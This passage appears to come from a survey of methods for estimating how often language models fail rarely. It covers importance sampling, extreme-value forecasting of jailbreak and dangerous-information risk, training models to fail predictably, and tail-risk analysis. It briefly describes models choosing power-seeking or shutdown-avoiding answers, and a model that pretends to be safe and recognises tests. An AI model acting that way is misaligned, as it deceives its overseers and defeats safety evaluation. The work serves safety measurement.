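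On misread handwritten digits, where extensive direct sampling provided the true rate, the method's average error was about 400 to 500 times smaller than that of traditional subset simulation. The jailbreak test used the representations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that checks conversations for unsafe content, and assumed that a chosen share of users were attackers. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the test can't show that the method is accurate to within 2.6%. The correction also needs labelled failures from the population of interest, which are scarce when failures are rare.

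In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation without access to the model's internals. They use another language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into artificial prompts, and the simulation gradually moves towards prompts that produce very long or repetitive answers. They applied it to ten open models, and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the vocabulary used. Eshra and colleagues describe these probabilities as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use.

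### How closely altered models reproduce real failures

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that make a behaviour common also preserve the forms it takes in the original model. They generated 50 million answers to each of 20 real user prompts with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. They used a simple text search to label the billion answers for behaviours such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They then built 21 tasks from the labelled answers, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

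For each method, they compared the altered model's examples of the behaviour with the original model's. One measure, the forward divergence, takes the original model's examples and averages the logarithm of how many times less probable each one is among the altered model's examples. A large value means the altered model misses much of what the original does. If the divergence is D, importance sampling needs very roughly e^D examples from the altered model.

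No method was both faithful and able to run with little compute. Steering and special instructions needed little compute but hardly improved beyond about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on genuine examples caught up with them after about a million runs and kept improving, but collecting the examples requires the direct sampling that these methods are meant to avoid.

On one swearing task, the fine-tuned model had a forward divergence of 3.1, so importance sampling would need about 20 examples. The best method of choosing among instructions had a divergence of 25.1, which implies about 80 billion examples. Steering reached 50, the highest value the scoring allowed, and its sample answer was mostly strings of broken words. But building the fine-tuned model took 3.7 million runs, while estimating this task's true rate of 5.6 per 100,000 to within 10% by counting directly would take about 1.8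 million.

These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues. Removing a model's tendency to refuse may produce much the same harmful answers that the original model occasionally writes, whereas pushing it to swear while explaining an idiom can easily produce text that the original would never write. The quality of an altered model therefore depends on the kind of failure, and success with one kind isn't good evidence of success with another. Xun and colleagues also found that letting the original model take over partway through an answer made the output more faithful to the original for every altered model they combined with it.

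### From small models to large agents

Xun and colleagues repeated some tests on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The methods that use little compute still produced distributions far from the original ones. They then went back to the small model and tested two behaviours that only a language model could grade, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these than on the main tasks, partly because differences between the original and altered models add up over a long answer.

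Importance sampling is hard to use on agents because they may write tens of thousands of tokens in one task. Tool results don't make the weights more variable as long as the tools respond to both models in the same way, because their probabilities then cancel. The agent's own tokens do, so importance sampling is most promising when a short passage decides whether the agent misbehaves. A developer could take a real record up to that passage and alter the model only there, using simulated tools like those OpenAI used for its coding agents.

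Graders are also less reliable for agents than for short code, and importance sampling magnifies their false alarms. In the ideal case with 900 rollouts and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, each real failure has a weight of 0.001, but an ordinary harmless output has a weight of about 1.1. If the grader wrongly flags one such output, the estimate rises to about 13 in 10,000. With only about 90 flagged rollouts, people can read them all and should start with those that have the largest weights. Extrapolation is less sensitive to false alarms, because one among 90 real failures raises the measured rate by only about 1%.

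The more accurate methods need access that developers have to their own models but outsiders have only to open ones. Developers also often have less safe versions of their models, but even they may lack a suitable version if a failure comes from a new ability that earlier versions lack.

For large agents, it is reasonable to test a method first on failures common enough to count directly in the same agent. If its estimates are good there, the developer can use it for rarer failures of a similar kind, but should treat the results as rough and possibly too low. The developer can also check the results against ordinary rollouts. If the method gives a rate of 1 in 10 million, 100,000 rollouts have only a 1% chance of containing a failure, so finding even one would be strong evidence that the altered model had missed something.

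## Forecasting failures across many more prompts than were tested

A failure may be rare because the prompts that can cause it rarely do, or because those prompts rarely occur. Importance sampling within one prompt can estimate how often that prompt produces the failure, but it gives no information about untested prompts.

Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in a million, and a developer runs 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each. If every prompt has the same risk, the developer has a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If one prompt in a million always causes it and the others never do, the chance is 0.1%.

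Most failures probably lie in between, with risks that vary widely across prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the risk of each test prompt and extrapolates from the riskiest ones to a much larger number of prompts.

### Three measures of risk

The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, p(x), or its chance of producing the failure. For n prompts in deployment, Jones and colleagues define three measures:

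- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts, max p(xᵢ).
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a threshold τ, or P(p(x) > τ).
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once, 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)).

The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no prompt is above a threshold of 50%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one prompt has a probability of 90% and the others zero, both risks are 90%. The worst-query risk matters most when people can share a prompt that works, and the aggregate risk matters most when a single failure would be a disaster.

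All three can be calculated from the upper end of the distribution of elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches. The forecast worst-query risk for n prompts is Q(n). The behaviour frequency is 1/n for the n at which Q(n) equals τ. For the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, using measured probabilities for ordinary prompts and forecast probabilities for prompts rarer than any in the test set.

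### Extending a line through the riskiest prompts

To forecast Q(n), they convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach each score:

log(share of prompts at or above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast score ψ = −(log n + b)/a. The corresponding probability is p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

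On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

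| Rarity of the prompt | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

A developer who had probably never seen the failure would therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 prompts to cause it about one time in 60. The aggregate risk for all 100,000 would be a little over 10%.

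The forecast is sensitive to the fitted points. Doubling the 1-in-1,000 prompt's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would raise the forecast to 3.9%, and halving it would lower the forecast to 0.6%. A tenfold increase would give 18%, and a tenfold decrease 0.03%.

Changes of that size can easily happen by chance. With 95% probability, the riskiest of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts is somewhere between a 1-in-270 prompt and a 1-in-40,000 prompt, rather than exactly a 1-in-1,000 prompt. In the example, its elicitation probability could be anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.8%, even if the line describes the model perfectly. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this noise but does not remove it.

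The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest of a large number of values follows one of three patterns, and a straight line fits the one called Gumbel. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power grows. The analogy makes the line plausible, but the line still has to be checked against data for each particular failure.

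### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The elicitation probability of a prompt was the chance that the model would respond with one fixed sentence containing the information, and this can be calculated exactly from a single run of the model. They made forecasts for four models, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts, and compared the forecasts with the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

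For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses the average and spread of all the test scores rather than focusing on the riskiest prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) with the extreme-value method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) with the log-normal fit. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit in 72%.

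The extreme-value forecasts were off by an average factor of 50, but the typical forecast was closer than that. Because 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer cannot tell beforehand which group a forecast belongs to.

The advantage over the log-normal fit depended on having enough test prompts. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude.

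| Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.37 | 2.26 |

With only 100 test prompts, the ten highest scores are a tenth of the set, so they may not show how the extremes behave.

The extreme-value method also forecast the other two measures more accurately. Its average error for the behaviour frequency was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. For the aggregate risk, with 1,000 test prompts, the errors were 1.3 for the extreme-value method and 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

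One fixed sentence poorly represents all the ways a model could give dangerous information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Repeated sampling adds another error, because the highest measured rates are partly due to chance. If 1,000 prompts all had an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, and a developer ran each 100 times, the ten highest measured rates would typically all be 4% or more. Extrapolating the line would then give even higher risks for a larger deployment, although no prompt's true probability was above 1%. The developer could avoid this by rerunning the top prompts and using only the new results.

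In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions for a particular use) and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. The model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

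No deployment in these tests was more than 1,000 times the size of the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the line to a deployment a million times the size of the test set, and no one has checked forecasts over that range.

### Kinds of prompt missing from the test set

Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that gets around the model's safeguards 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompts, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly include some. The line through the ordinary prompts might forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% when the true figure is 90%. A better curve would not help, because the scores of ordinary prompts may contain no information about the trick.

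Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate this problem from other causes of error. For the highest score in deployment, they show that

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is random noise that tends to make forecasts too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a 1-in-1,001 prompt, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,780. The method treats the tenth riskiest as a 1-in-100 prompt, and its average rarity is about 1 in 105. Because the error is largest for the riskiest prompts, the line rises too fast. This is consistent with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which were too low in only a third of cases. Plotting the points at slightly different positions would remove the average bias but leave the noise.

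The curvature term appears when the true relationship is not a straight line. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. The occupancy term covers kinds of prompt that occur in deployment but not in the test set, and it always lowers the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the usual overestimate is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points fitted, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin should add one to an accurate forecast. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which presents the same decomposition, however, describes the overestimate as erring on the side of safety.

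Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too low on prompts from real users. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven open models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

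These results are probably a better guide to real use than the original tests. The prompts for each dangerous substance all came from one model following one set of instructions, so a random sample of them was unlikely to miss an important kind, whereas real users are much more varied.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

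A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous, since frequent failures are easy to predict. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk.

The main language-model test was a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly eight. Training the model simply to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both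 approaches made leaks far less likely.

The gain was smaller in a simulated maze where an agent had to avoid traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. Forecast training did better only after a further correction to both sets of forecasts, which raised its factor to 52 and ordinary training's to 26.

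On the toxic prompts, the first training runs ruined the model's replies. Gentler training kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

This only partly answers the objection about missing kinds of prompt. The training needs a large set of prompts that already contains the rare kinds, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the result only on new examples of the kinds used in training. A developer who already has examples of a dangerous trick can test it directly. The results don't suggest that the forecast would cover a trick that users invent after release. The method is more useful for a developer who must make many forecasts from small test sets, for example each time a customer sets up the same model for a new purpose.

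Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and the trained version leaked it in none.

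### New wordings of tested questions

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed target sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They then calculated the probability that at least one of n new prompts would have an elicitation probability above τ:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of prompts at or below τ, estimated from the test set. This is the formula for finding at least one case in a survey.

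They had another language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then used a random 30% of the 7,725 results (the test set) to predict the rest (the deployment set). The predictions were close to the observed values. However, the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and almost every request in it also had a version in the test set. The experiment shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of requests already tested, but it doesn't show whether the method works for new kinds of request.

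The wording of a request mattered a great deal. Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of obeying one request, but a simple rewording raised the chance to 0.15%. A developer who tests only one version of each request could miss most of the risk, even if the list of requests is complete.

### Prompts that pass five tests

Developers often run each test prompt only a few times. If a prompt produces no failures in five answers, its elicitation probability could still be as high as 45%, according to the exact formula behind the rule of three.

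In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each on two open models, then 150 times each in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Overall failure rate, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
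| Of these, failed at least once in 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The extra runs barely changed the overall failure rate, but they showed that many more prompts could produce a failure. Repeating prompts therefore mainly helps to find and fix specific failures.

To choose which prompts to repeat, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict failures from a prompt's text and the five-run results of other prompts. The 10% of apparently safe prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures did nearly as well, finding 24% and 17%.

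Some of the hidden failures may be false alarms. The automatic grader matched a person's judgment on only 80% of 200 answers. If it wrongly flagged even 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, 14% of harmless prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs, close to the 16% reported for Qwen.

### Estimating risk without finding a failing input

Much of this work followed two 2024 publications by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set out the problem and compared solutions on very small models. These models always output their most probable next token, so a given input either always produced the target output or never did, and the probability of that output depended only on how rare the inputs that produced it were.

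They generated random inputs of eight types and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token. The true rates, found by running about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, gave the best results. The alternative was to model the network's activations. One version splits the activations just before the output into two parts and assumes they vary independently. Each run's first part can then be combined with every run's second part, so 65,000 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial samples. This did better than direct sampling.

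Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the alternative to importance sampling. If a program computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, importance sampling would fail because nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But we can still estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this reasoning to catastrophic behaviour. A model that is only pretending to be safe might recognise nearly every test, and testers might never find an input that exposes it. Analysing its internal workings might still show that it would sometimes act dangerously. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was active on 1% of inputs, the estimated probability would be 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰.

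That figure depends on the features being independent, an assumption that Butler and Finelli criticised in calculations for aircraft software. If one unusual situation activates all 20 features and occurs once in a million inputs, the true probability is at least one in a million. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

The later forecasting papers used more practical methods. Jones and colleagues can forecast without having seen a failure, but they need test prompts with measurable elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues still have to produce failures and count them. Neither paper derives a probability from a model's internal structure alone. Schwarzer and Niekum chose extrapolation over importance sampling partly because deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous, even during a test.
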